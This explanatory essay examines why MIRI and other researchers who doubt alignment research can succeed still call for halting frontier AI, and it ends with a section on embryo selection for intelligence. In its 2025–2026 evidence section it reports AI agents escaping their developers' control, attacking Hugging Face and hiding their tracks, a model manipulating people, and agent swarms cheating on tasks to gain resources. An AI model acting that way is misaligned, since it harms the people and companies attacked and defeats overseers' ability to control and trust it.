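# Why people who doubt alignment research can succeed still want to pause frontier AI

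## Why the position looks contradictory

Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and AI company employees have asked governments or companies to stop or greatly slow the development of the most capable AI systems. They usually argue that research on making these systems safe lags behind work on making them more capable, and that a stop would let it catch up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants a longer and stricter stop than most of them do, yet expects very little from the research. In *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of its case, its research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon and forcefully. MIRI also says there that it does not think even a well-funded crash programme would find a way to make superhuman AI safe.

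These views look contradictory because anyone who expects the research to fail would seem to have no use for the extra time. In his 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith asks what the time is for and lists several possible uses besides safety research. Which use makes sense depends on what exactly a person doubts, and people who say "alignment won't work" doubt quite different things.

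### Alignment, superintelligence and the kinds of pause

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it keeps to a set of principles in unfamiliar or hostile situations, and even when it believes nobody is watching. When Pachocki discusses the long-term importance of alignment, he means value alignment.

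MIRI uses "alignment" more narrowly, for the problem of steering superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at practically every mental task. This difference causes some of the confusion. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor. MIRI could accept that and still call alignment unsolved, because on its view the good behaviour of a system that has no chance of taking over is little evidence of how a system with such a chance would behave.

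Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones, so what counts as frontier changes as systems improve. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposed to stop the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced several times.

A pause here means any deliberate stop or long slowdown in frontier AI development, and proposals differ enormously in length. The best-known early one came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, whose *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains its call for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. MIRI thinks preparing for superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers. Others would rather slow down than stop. The opening post of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*,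 a 2026 debate on the forum LessWrong, suggests spreading a year of progress at the 2025 rate over five to ten years.

Proposals also differ in who stops. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A later report, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), describes a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development. That pause was temporary and involved only one company. MIRI proposes what it calls a halt, a worldwide ban enforced by governments with no fixed end date. It says that rules in the United States and a few close allies would not be enough.

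### The usual argument: safety research needs time to catch up

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the usual argument in 2023, starting with the size of the danger. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at 10 to 90 percent if developers built very powerful AI soon, on roughly the path they were then following. He also saw a more than 10 percent chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world would arrive within a few years.

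He thought the world was not ready for that. Companies would need years to secure their models against theft, and alignment needed scientific breakthroughs that nobody could put a date on, so even decades might not be enough.

His argument depends mostly on his next premise, that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment by studying existing models, while a modest increase in scale might produce something catastrophic. If both are true, researchers who build a bigger model take on new danger and learn little that they could not learn more safely from the models they have. Locking the bigger model away would not fully remove the danger, since a thief might take it and somebody might later find ways to make it more capable.

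If the choice had been his alone, Karnofsky would have had the whole world stop making general AI more capable and stop building the hardware for the largest training runs. Work would resume once it was clear how to go a little further at negligible risk, and then stop again. He thought this cycle could reasonably last decades. He was much less sure about the partial pauses that might be politically achievable, some of which he expected to make the race worse. In practice he favoured policies in which companies promise to stop under stated conditions.

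That argument was about the models of 2023. Companies have since scaled far past GPT-4 without the catastrophe that Karnofsky found hard to rule out. This doesn't refute him, because he never predicted a disaster at the next step in scaling, but anyone who makes the argument today has to apply it to current models.

Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, argues that safety progress takes time, and that at each stage of development people need enough of it to make sure the next stage's AIs will not destroy humanity. Like Karnofsky, he pictures repeated checks rather than a single pause after which the race resumes. The main change since 2023 is in who does the research. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too few and too slow and hopes AI systems will do most of the work, so he wants any restraint to leave room for capable models and the computing power to run them.

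Pachocki observes that concrete advances in alignment have tended to come with advances in AI generally. One of his examples is monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which became possible only once companies had built models that reason this way. If that pattern holds, a full stop might slow the research it is supposed to help, which is a difficulty even for people who are optimistic about that research. Pachocki wants to combine coordinated slowdowns with research that improves alignment alongside capability. One participant in *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* replies that hardly anyone has yet worked on theoretical alignment, and that governments could lift a pause if researchers turned out to need better models.

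Both sides of that exchange assume that research produces results. For Carlsmith, the value of another year's delay depends heavily on how much risk that year's research removes. If it removes none, supporters of a pause need a reason other than the catch-up argument.

### Agreement on the pause, disagreement on its use

The wording of the proposals tends to hide this. PauseAI wants a pause "until we know how to build them safely". In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. MIRI, too, wants nobody to build it at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can do so without destroying themselves. All three statements use "until" without specifying who is supposed to bring the condition about, or how.

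The disagreement became public in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, not to slow it immediately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints the letter with a clause-by-clause criticism by Nate Soares of MIRI. The signatories wrote that society may need to buy time to "address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight". Soares was glad that they admitted the need for time and wanted it as much as they did, but he saw little value in most of what they planned to do with it. He asked what good security measures would be against machines that improve themselves, and how oversight would solve the problem. He thought the way to address the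 largest emerging risk was never to build the AI that would pose it.

### Three different doubts

Many people doubt only that alignment research will succeed in time. Karnofsky and Carlsmith hold this view, as does Pachocki, who believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. At least some of the letter's signatories share it too. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that efforts to reduce the risks may fail to keep up with development. A person can hold this doubt very strongly and still make the catch-up argument. Someone who is 95 percent sure that alignment will fail in a race has, if anything, a better reason to stop the race than someone who thinks the odds are even. The obvious use of a pause is then more alignment research, including many experiments on existing models.

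Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Soares go further and doubt that present-day humans can solve alignment. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the problem does not look fundamentally unsolvable, but that researchers at today's level of intelligence cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that is convincing but wrong. They compare these researchers to alchemists who were sure they were close to turning lead into gold. The alchemists could fail and try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect that to be possible with superintelligence. If they are right, giving the same people more years would produce more proposals but no better way of choosing between them. For a pause to help solve alignment, it would have to change who does the research or what kind of research they do.

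This claim is narrower than it may sound. Another page on the same site, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, describes alignment as far beyond what today's researchers can solve "on the first critical try". That leaves open whether ordinary people could solve it if they could fail safely and learn from their failures. As Carlsmith points out, Yudkowsky has also expressed support for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), so even he doesn't dismiss all work on current models.

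MIRI's position lies somewhere between these two doubts. In *The Problem*, it argues that a crash programme would probably fail, partly for organisational reasons, because too few experts can recognise a bad proposal and too many people have an incentive to oversell their own. It also mentions several generations of researchers, which suggests that people of ordinary ability might succeed given a very long time. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on making researchers more intelligent. These hopes differ slightly, but a six-month pause would be nearly useless for either.

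A smaller group holds that success is impossible in principle. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however capable the AI becomes. "A pause is not enough," he said, and asked for a permanent ban. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an article in Scientific American, cites his work in stating that the alignment problem has no solution. Stop AI, a civil resistance group, also wants a permanent ban, on the grounds that no experiment could show that an AI smarter than all of humanity will stay safe forever. People who hold this view see a pause as at most a step towards a ban, not as time for alignment research. PauseAI would lift its pause if researchers found a safe method, but keep it permanently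 if the problem turned out to be unsolvable.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from attributing to MIRI both Yampolskiy's doubt and Karnofsky's reason for pausing, which nobody could sensibly hold together. MIRI actually claims that the problem probably has a solution but that today's field is in no position to find it. That claim is consistent with wanting more time, provided that the time changes something about the field or the world around it.

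### What the pessimists hope to gain

The most common hope is for more intelligent people. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) understands Yudkowsky's main idea to be that the world delays powerful AI for a while, and then very smart people solve alignment. Others hope for a new theory of how intelligence and goals work that would let researchers predict what a superintelligence will do before anyone switches it on. Governments could also use the time to build what MIRI calls an "off switch", the monitoring and legal machinery for shutting down frontier projects wherever they are. Even if nobody ever solved anything, everyone now alive would gain years of life that an early catastrophe would take away.

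Yudkowsky and Soares don't ask their allies to agree on this list. They expect to argue about human enhancement after the immediate danger has passed, and they want the AI companies shut down first. They say their preferred plan could not be carried out during an AI race, because even researchers well beyond Einstein's level would probably need years or decades to work on the problem.

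## How MIRI went from alignment research to calling for a halt

MIRI first wanted to build the technology it now wants governments to ban, then spent most of its history trying to solve alignment. Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. According to the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, he dropped that assumption when he first looked into how to make such an AI friendly, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it mostly tried to build communities of people who cared about threats to human survival and about reasoning well.

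### The research programmes of 2013 and 2017

From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, mathematical research on what goals, reasoning and agency are. It also tried to help the young alignment field outside MIRI get a good start. In 2017, a year MIRI later called a big transition, it took on new projects that relied much more on programming. It kept most of the new work unpublished.

Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the idea in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Companies train modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts an enormous number of internal values a little at a time so that the system's outputs score better. Nobody picks the individual values or can easily tell what they do. Soares and his colleagues hoped to find a practical way to build AI that people could align, without using gradient descent.

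By December 2020 Soares considered that project to have "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the theory behind it was wrong. They also thought very capable AI might arrive fairly soon, so research that moved too slowly was worth giving up even if it might have worked eventually. Some staff left and others tried to rescue the work. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the underlying theory.

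The failure of one programme at MIRI, a small organisation that spent a little over $7.4 million in total in 2020, is weak evidence that nobody can solve alignment. MIRI's leaders didn't present it as proof of that. They had long been pessimistic about most proposals from other researchers, and they wrote that losing faith in their own approach had not raised their opinion of the alternatives. By the end of 2020, their preferred approach had failed and they had no replacement.

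### From regrouping to the TIME article

In September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions from anonymous invitees in an online chat, later released as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. When one participant asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he answered that it was technical. He said that even if the leading projects cooperated, they could not align a powerful system in the few months or two years before somebody less careful built one.

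Another participant suggested stirring up public fear of AI research to slow it down. Yudkowsky asked how much time that would gain, perhaps three months or two years, and added, "What's that delay for, if we all die at the end?" People now raise the same objection to MIRI's call for a halt. Yudkowsky did see some value in delay, writing that a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately. But he had no plan for using a longer delay, and he did not think anyone could impose one. He said even a handful of major governments would fail unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

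Yudkowsky's public statements then became more pessimistic. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the later book. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment or even try very hard.

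On 29 March 2023, the day the Future of Life Institute released its letter asking for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky explained in TIME magazine why he had not signed it. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI, and to track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power for any training run and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

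The enforcement proposal drew the most attention. Yudkowsky wrote that countries in the agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even if its owner had stayed outside the agreement and had nuclear weapons. In notes added over the next two days, he denied having proposed a nuclear first strike. He meant that these countries should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. His 2023 proposal called for the kind of action he had assumed governments would not take, which was why he had ruled out a political solution in 2021.

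He also suggested that a halt might have to last for decades. Getting from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He hinted at another use for that time when he wrote that, if he could write the laws himself, he might exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, though he would drop the exemption at once if it complicated the ban. In an interview soon afterwards, he said that alignment would not be solved in a few years and that the exemption was meant to help make people smarter, which gave him an answer to the question he had asked in 2021.

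He did not expect anyone to adopt the proposal. He wrote in the notes that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he did not believe this last resort was really available.

### Why MIRI expects little from present research

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their reasons most fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's central claim as a prediction that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. Soares (2026) restates the thesis in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, where he expects everyone to die if somebody builds smarter-than-human AI with "anything remotely like the current techniques". His claim and most of the arguments for it are about today's methods and today's field.

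One argument, made in MIRI's 2024 update, is that the field mostly studies topics other than the core difficulties, or sets up the problem so that those difficulties disappear. Roughly, the core difficulty is getting a system much smarter than its makers to want what they intend, and to keep wanting it once it could overpower them. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is useful, but it doesn't address this difficulty because the chatbot can't overpower anyone.

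MIRI makes a similar complaint about plans to let AI do the research, as Carlsmith hopes it will. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the If Anyone Builds It website that an AI able to solve a problem the best human researchers can't would have to be smart enough to be dangerous. They add that developers couldn't safely train a narrow specialist either, because they have no known correct answers to train it on and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. This argument seems strongest for grand proposals about superintelligence. It is weaker for the many smaller questions in alignment research that people can settle by experiment.

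Yudkowsky and Soares also describe AI as grown and not designed, because engineers write the training procedure and the procedure produces the system. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky called the results "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers". If developers find that a model lies, they can train it further until it stops lying in the tests, without knowing whether the tendency is gone or just harder to see. A bridge engineer, by contrast, can usually trace a fault to a part and redesign it.

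A related doubt is whether lessons from weak AI systems carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky gave an example in a 2023 talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Suppose people press a thumbs-up button when they think an AI has done well. As long as they can judge its work, the button roughly rewards good work. Once the AI is smarter than they are, it operates in conditions its training never covered, and nothing guarantees that the goals it learned from the button still match what they intended. He expects the same problem when a second AI presses the button.

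The LessWrong post *Contra Collier on IABIED* responds to Clara Collier's criticism of the book in the magazine *Asterisk*. A commenter there makes a reasonable objection to this step. AI will keep improving until superintelligence arrives, so its builders will have studied systems far closer to it than today's, and may have much better tools. The commenter argues that MIRI can be certain of failure only if there is a sudden break between the last safe system and the first dangerous one. Without such a break, MIRI's case might still be plausible, but not certain. Supporters of MIRI could answer that even with gradual progress, there is a point when an AI first becomes able to win, and nobody can rehearse that moment with a weaker system.

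Yudkowsky calls that moment the "first critical try." In TIME he complained that the field doesn't meet even the standards for a bridge meant to carry a couple of thousand cars, although a mistake with AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. So he takes no comfort from the history of technology, in which early rockets exploded and later ones flew.

Yudkowsky's last reason concerns institutions. In 2023 he posted, "I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get to alignment", even after 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would first have to become more intelligent. He argued that today's civilisation and its academic bureaucracy cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, much as he doubts that individual researchers can recognise a real solution. If he is right, money and prestige will go to whatever looks convincing.

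### The decision of January 2024

MIRI made the change official in January 2024, in a strategy update by its new chief executive. It would probably put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity's understanding had "drastically changed" and nobody careless or malicious could get hold of the systems.

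MIRI gave two reasons for changing its mind. First, it had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023, its researchers' median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as broadly capable as people, was nine years away. Second, it had become slightly more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article had been TIME's most visited page for a week. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

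MIRI wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Its case for policy work rests only on this comparison. For illustration, if a treaty had a 5 percent chance of preventing disaster and research without a treaty had a 1 percent chance, the treaty would be the better option, even though both chances would be terrible. MIRI can therefore consistently promote a policy that it expects governments to reject.

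The two plans also depend on each other. MIRI said it had grown more pessimistic about whether technical research would have time to produce results unless policy gave the field more. That is close to the ordinary catch-up argument. MIRI said in 2024 that it was continuing its alignment research programmes and expanding its research team, so as an organisation it had not given up on alignment research.

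This reasoning has a gap, though, because a small organisation can sometimes add more to a plan that is less likely to succeed. Thousands of people can lobby governments, but very few can do the kind of research MIRI had done for a decade. One of MIRI's own staff raised this problem in a note to the update.

### Disagreement inside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who wrote that note, accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation. But she thought its greater advantage in the medium to long term was research that regulators could use, such as safety standards based on scientifically sound measurements, and she wanted it to hire more people for empirical work. She thought government advisers and decision-makers at the AI companies lacked strong technical arguments for the risk, ideally backed by experiments, more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected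 more from influencing the companies and building a scientific consensus than from substantial regulation within one to three years.

Almost three years later there is no international halt, which fits her doubts about quick political success. This doesn't show that her own plan would have done better, since nobody tried it at MIRI on the scale she wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares differ over why the outlook is so bad, although they ended up recommending much the same thing. In his 2022 post on the "sharp left turn", his name for the point at which an AI's abilities outrun its alignment, Soares complained that many people wrongly took him to believe that alignment was extraordinarily difficult technically. He thought it was "a normal problem of mastering some scientific field", perhaps somewhat harder than others because intelligence is more complicated than physics, or perhaps somewhat easier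 because people can observe a working mind from the inside. It was trickier because researchers had to master the subject before spending much time around the dangerous systems. He had lost hope because almost nobody was working on the hard parts, and he did not expect most researchers to see the need until it was too late.

If that diagnosis is right, a long halt could help simply by giving researchers time to notice the hard parts and work on them. Yudkowsky was much less hopeful about this in his 2023 post, because the same institutions would judge the results. Yet by January 2024, according to a footnote in MIRI's update, both he and Soares believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability, but leave it to people with enhanced minds. Soares may have become more pessimistic, or he may have thought that even a normal scientific problem is too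 hard when a mistake could be fatal. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, commented under the update that some of their colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares.

Some readers thought the whole leadership had given up too easily. One commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so the lack of progress proved little. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the idea. The commenter thought that people without any enhancement might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The comparison with physics shows that a field can be stuck because of a mistaken assumption and then progress suddenly, but it doesn't show that alignment is such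 a field. The cases also differ because physicists could test relativity without risking everyone's life.

### Wei Dai's objection and Rob Bensinger's reply

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has argued with MIRI about strategy since at least 2011, agrees that a pause is justified but thinks MIRI is too sure of its view. In the comments on the update, he recalled that he used to think MIRI overconfident about how quickly it could solve alignment itself. He now thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how difficult the problem was. He thought it unlikely that anyone could know this so far in advance, and what he had read of MIRI's arguments had not convinced him.

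Dai also warned that if alignment appears to make progress in the next few years, people will remember that MIRI said it wouldn't. This would damage MIRI's reputation equally whether the progress was real or fake in a way that most people cannot detect. MIRI might then find it impossible to switch to other arguments about AI risk, and the damage could spread to everyone who had called for a pause. Dai also pointed out that if institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work, as Yudkowsky believes, then policymakers cannot tell that Yudkowsky is right either. Dai suggested giving them additional reasons to slow down.

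His case for a pause depends little on MIRI's certainty. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half. Even if alignment succeeded, he thought disaster was about as likely as not for other reasons, such as people misusing the power that AI gives them. Together, those figures imply a 75 percent chance of losing most of what the future could hold, whether or not humanity goes extinct. He considered that more than enough to justify something like a pause.

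Bensinger replied that MIRI tells people what it believes and should be held accountable for bad predictions. He preferred to argue openly when progress was illusory and to admit when major progress was real, since that would be a reason to be less confident in a shutdown. He also denied that MIRI's whole case depended on one claim. A policymaker can find good evidence that alignment is unsolved, that experts disagree on how to solve it, and that many leading figures see a serious chance of not solving it in time. MIRI's stronger claim, that a solution is probably generations away, is much harder for an outsider to check, but a policymaker doesn't have to accept it to be worried.

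He was unwilling to rely on some of Dai's other reasons. He argued that if governments mainly fear bad people using superintelligence, they will conclude that good people should build it first, and they will race. He thought it very unlikely that anyone could control the first superintelligent systems. He also conceded that he would be far less keen on government intervention without the premise that alignment will not be solved in time.

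This is a good answer to the charge of bad tactics, because an organisation that hid its main reason would deserve less trust. It does little to answer the charge of overconfidence. Bensinger said real progress would change his view, but MIRI's arguments about weak systems and the first critical try imply that success with existing models is only weak evidence of such progress. Neither he nor Dai specified a result that both would accept as real progress.

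### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Events over the next two years gave both sides evidence for their views. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) review the year since the book came out. They report that AI agents had learned to do software tasks that take a person hours, and that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Most of the review concerns agents that escaped their developers' control. By their account, agents inside OpenAI began breaking out of their confines in May, soon reached the internet, and in July attacked other companies, including Hugging Face. In a similar incident that month, an Anthropic model manipulated people. The three also describe swarms of OpenAI agents that coordinated to cheat on their tasks and gain resources, and they stress that OpenAI disclosed little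 until the end of July and that worse details emerged in August.

Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* that the Hugging Face attack involved about 700 agents, many of which tried to hide what they had done. Soares told an interviewer that the incident gave him hope because it had shown parts of his argument in public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm. He still thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left.

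People who are more hopeful about alignment can cite evidence from the models' ordinary behaviour, such as Pachocki's report on GPT-6 Astra. Some of the book's critics instead complain that it lacks evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) consider it the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but object that readers who expect proof from its title will not find much. Kraus thinks the case rests on unsettled questions.

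The breakouts of 2026 don't settle whether alignment research can succeed. If good behaviour in today's models is poor evidence about a superintelligence, bad behaviour can't be strong evidence either, though it is somewhat more informative. An agent that breaks out and covers its tracks shows that current methods failed on a system much weaker than the one MIRI worries about, and it would be odd to expect them to work better on a harder case. A well-behaved model shows only that they worked on the easier one. The breakouts therefore weaken the claim that companies already have alignment under control. They do much less to show that more research on these models would be useless, and may even have given researchers non-catastrophic failures to study.

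Opinion has moved towards MIRI on the danger, but much less on the research. Soares writes that a weaker form of his view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, has become mainstream among AI researchers. In November 2016, Paul Christiano's "Prosaic AI alignment" urged researchers to work out how to align AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. Morgan S (2026), in *"Prosaic AI alignment": 10 years later*, describes this as more or less the standard way of thinking in a field that has become steadily more empirical. MIRI began looking for new foundations only a few months after Christiano's post, and gave up its main attempt within four years.

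In November 2026 Christiano called for a pause. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and wants development to stop until alignment and security are in a much better state. This is the same catch-up argument, now made by the researcher who did most to define the approach that MIRI distrusts. In October 2026 Soares was asked what he would fund with an unlimited budget. He said he would buy the chip supply chain and stop selling chips, and he did not name any research.

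## Making people smarter so that they can solve alignment

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that humanity use biotechnology during a halt to make some people more intelligent than anyone now alive, and leave alignment to them. They currently find this the most promising use of a halt, but they call it very uncertain whether it would work in practice, and they also want humanity to invest in other options that don't involve AI. They are more confident that the idea deserves much more money and research than it gets.

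The argument starts from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that today's researchers, like the alchemists, can't tell a real solution from a convincing mistake. They attribute this to human weakness rather than to the problem itself. In their view, a careful enough thinker ought to notice the difference, but even modern scientists cling to favourite theories until experiments force them to let go, and some hold on even then.

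Yudkowsky and Soares cite Einstein's work on general relativity as evidence that people can sometimes do better. He reached the theory from a few faint hints in the data, long before clocks on satellites directly showed its effect on time. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could do this reliably. Such people would still make mistakes, but they would notice when they were making excuses for an idea, they wouldn't be systematically overconfident in an unfamiliar field, and the designs they expected to work would work. Einstein's career suggests that his level might not be enough, since he spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never succeeded.

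The plan is for researchers with enhanced intelligence to design a superintelligence that they understand and whose goals match humanity's, so that nobody has to control it afterwards. Sceptics sometimes ask how a person with an IQ of 200 could control an AI that is ten times smarter, but the researchers would only need to be intelligent enough to design it this way.

A better objection is that careful institutions might correct overconfidence more easily than biological enhancement could. A halt would give time to train researchers for ten years instead of five, or to pay rival teams to find faults in every proposal. That would help where reviewers can recognise a fault once someone points it out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that reviewers could, but the field is too young to have tried this for long.

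### How much smarter they would have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how much smarter people would need to be, but tsvibt's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), a survey of the possible routes, sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the average. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 15 points, so this would be an IQ of 205. About one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the average, and about one in a trillion is seven. The target is this high because tsvibt thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that people now alive can't solve in the few decades available.

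An IQ of 205 has no exact meaning, because IQ tests rank people against each other and nobody is at that level. The target is still useful for roughly judging each route. Even if a couple's children would otherwise average 130, a method would have to add 75 points to reach 205.

### Choosing among embryos

Clinics already offer one of the routes, embryo selection. Doctors fertilise several eggs in the laboratory, and technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA. In the simplest version in Gwern's *Embryo selection*, doctors rank the embryos by a single polygenic score and implant them one by one. A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate those effects by comparing the DNA and test results of very large numbers of people.

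The gain depends on how much the embryos' scores differ. Suppose a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ among unrelated people. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² points. Variation between siblings accounts for only half of the genetic variance in a population, so among one couple's embryos the figure falls to 15 × √(R²/2). The best of n embryos lies on average i(n) standard deviations above the average embryo, where i(n) is a number that statisticians can look up. This gives:

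expected gain ≈ i(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

For ten embryos, i is 1.54. If the score explains 10 percent of the variance, R²/2 is 0.05 and its square root is about 0.22, so choosing the best of ten gains about 5 points. The same formula gives these results for other cases:

| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 points | 4 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 4 points | 5 points | 9 points |
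| 20 | 4 points | 6 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 6 points | 8 points | 15 points |
| 1,000 | 8 points | 11 points | 20 points |

The right-hand column assumes a score that captures roughly what recent whole-genome studies suggest genetic variants could explain. Adding embryos helps very little, and a typical round of IVF yields about five.

The best-known test of embryo selection is *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, published in Cell in 2019. Because real embryos would take years to grow up, the study used the genomes of real people to simulate five embryos per couple. According to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, choosing the embryo with the highest score raised IQ by about 2.5 points on average. The formula gives the same result for a score that explains about 4 percent of the variance in IQ.

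Any one family's result also depends heavily on luck. The same researchers looked at 28 large families with grown children and checwhether the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that this was true in only seven families, and that in five the predicted tallest child was shorter than the family's average. Height scores were much more accurate than IQ scores, so predictions should be even less reliable for parents who choose an embryo for IQ.

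More accurate genetic scores make embryo selection more effective, up to a point. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* simulated 100,000 families using the most accurate score that a large sibling study seemed to allow, one that explains 14 percent of the variance. Picking the best of ten embryos with that score gained about 6 IQ points. The article compares this gain to the difference of about 8 points between one person's results on tests taken a month apart. That comparison slightly understates the gain, because the noise averages out over repeated tests while a real gain remains.

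Commercial scores have since come close to that limit. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company Herasight sells an IQ predictor worth 6 to 9 points. The makers of one commercial score tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large British health database. Its correlation with a short reasoning test was 0.41 among unrelated people and 0.36 within families. On those figures, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 6 IQ points. The test has only 13 questions, and correcting for its unreliability raises the within-family correlation to 0.46 and the gain to about 7 points. The makers keep secret how the score is calculated, so outsiders can't check its accuracy.

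The drop from 0.41 to 0.36 has a different cause from the halving of the variance in the formula. Among unrelated people, a score works partly because it reflects their ancestry, or their parents' genes and so the kind of home they grew up in. Siblings have the same ancestry and parents, so that part of the prediction doesn't help choose between them. An R² measured among unrelated people therefore makes embryo selection look more effective than it is. People also tend to marry others like themselves, which can make their embryos more alike. Most scores are based on data from people of European descent and work considerably worse for everyone else.

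A gain of five to nine IQ points may matter to parents, but the argument requires roughly ten times as much. If every couple used the method and the whole population gained 5 points, the share of people with an IQ above 160 would roughly quadruple. If only one couple in a hundred used it, that share would rise by about 3 percent, and neither scenario would produce a group of researchers smarter than Einstein.

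### Repeated selection and germline editing

Large gains require selecting more than once per generation. Carl Shulman first described a way to do this in 2009, called iterated embryo selection. Scientists would pick the best embryo from a batch, turn its stem cells into eggs or sperm, combine these with cells from other good embryos, and select again from the new batch. According to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, this fits several generations of breeding into a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up, and could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. The main obstacle is making working eggs and sperm from stem cells.

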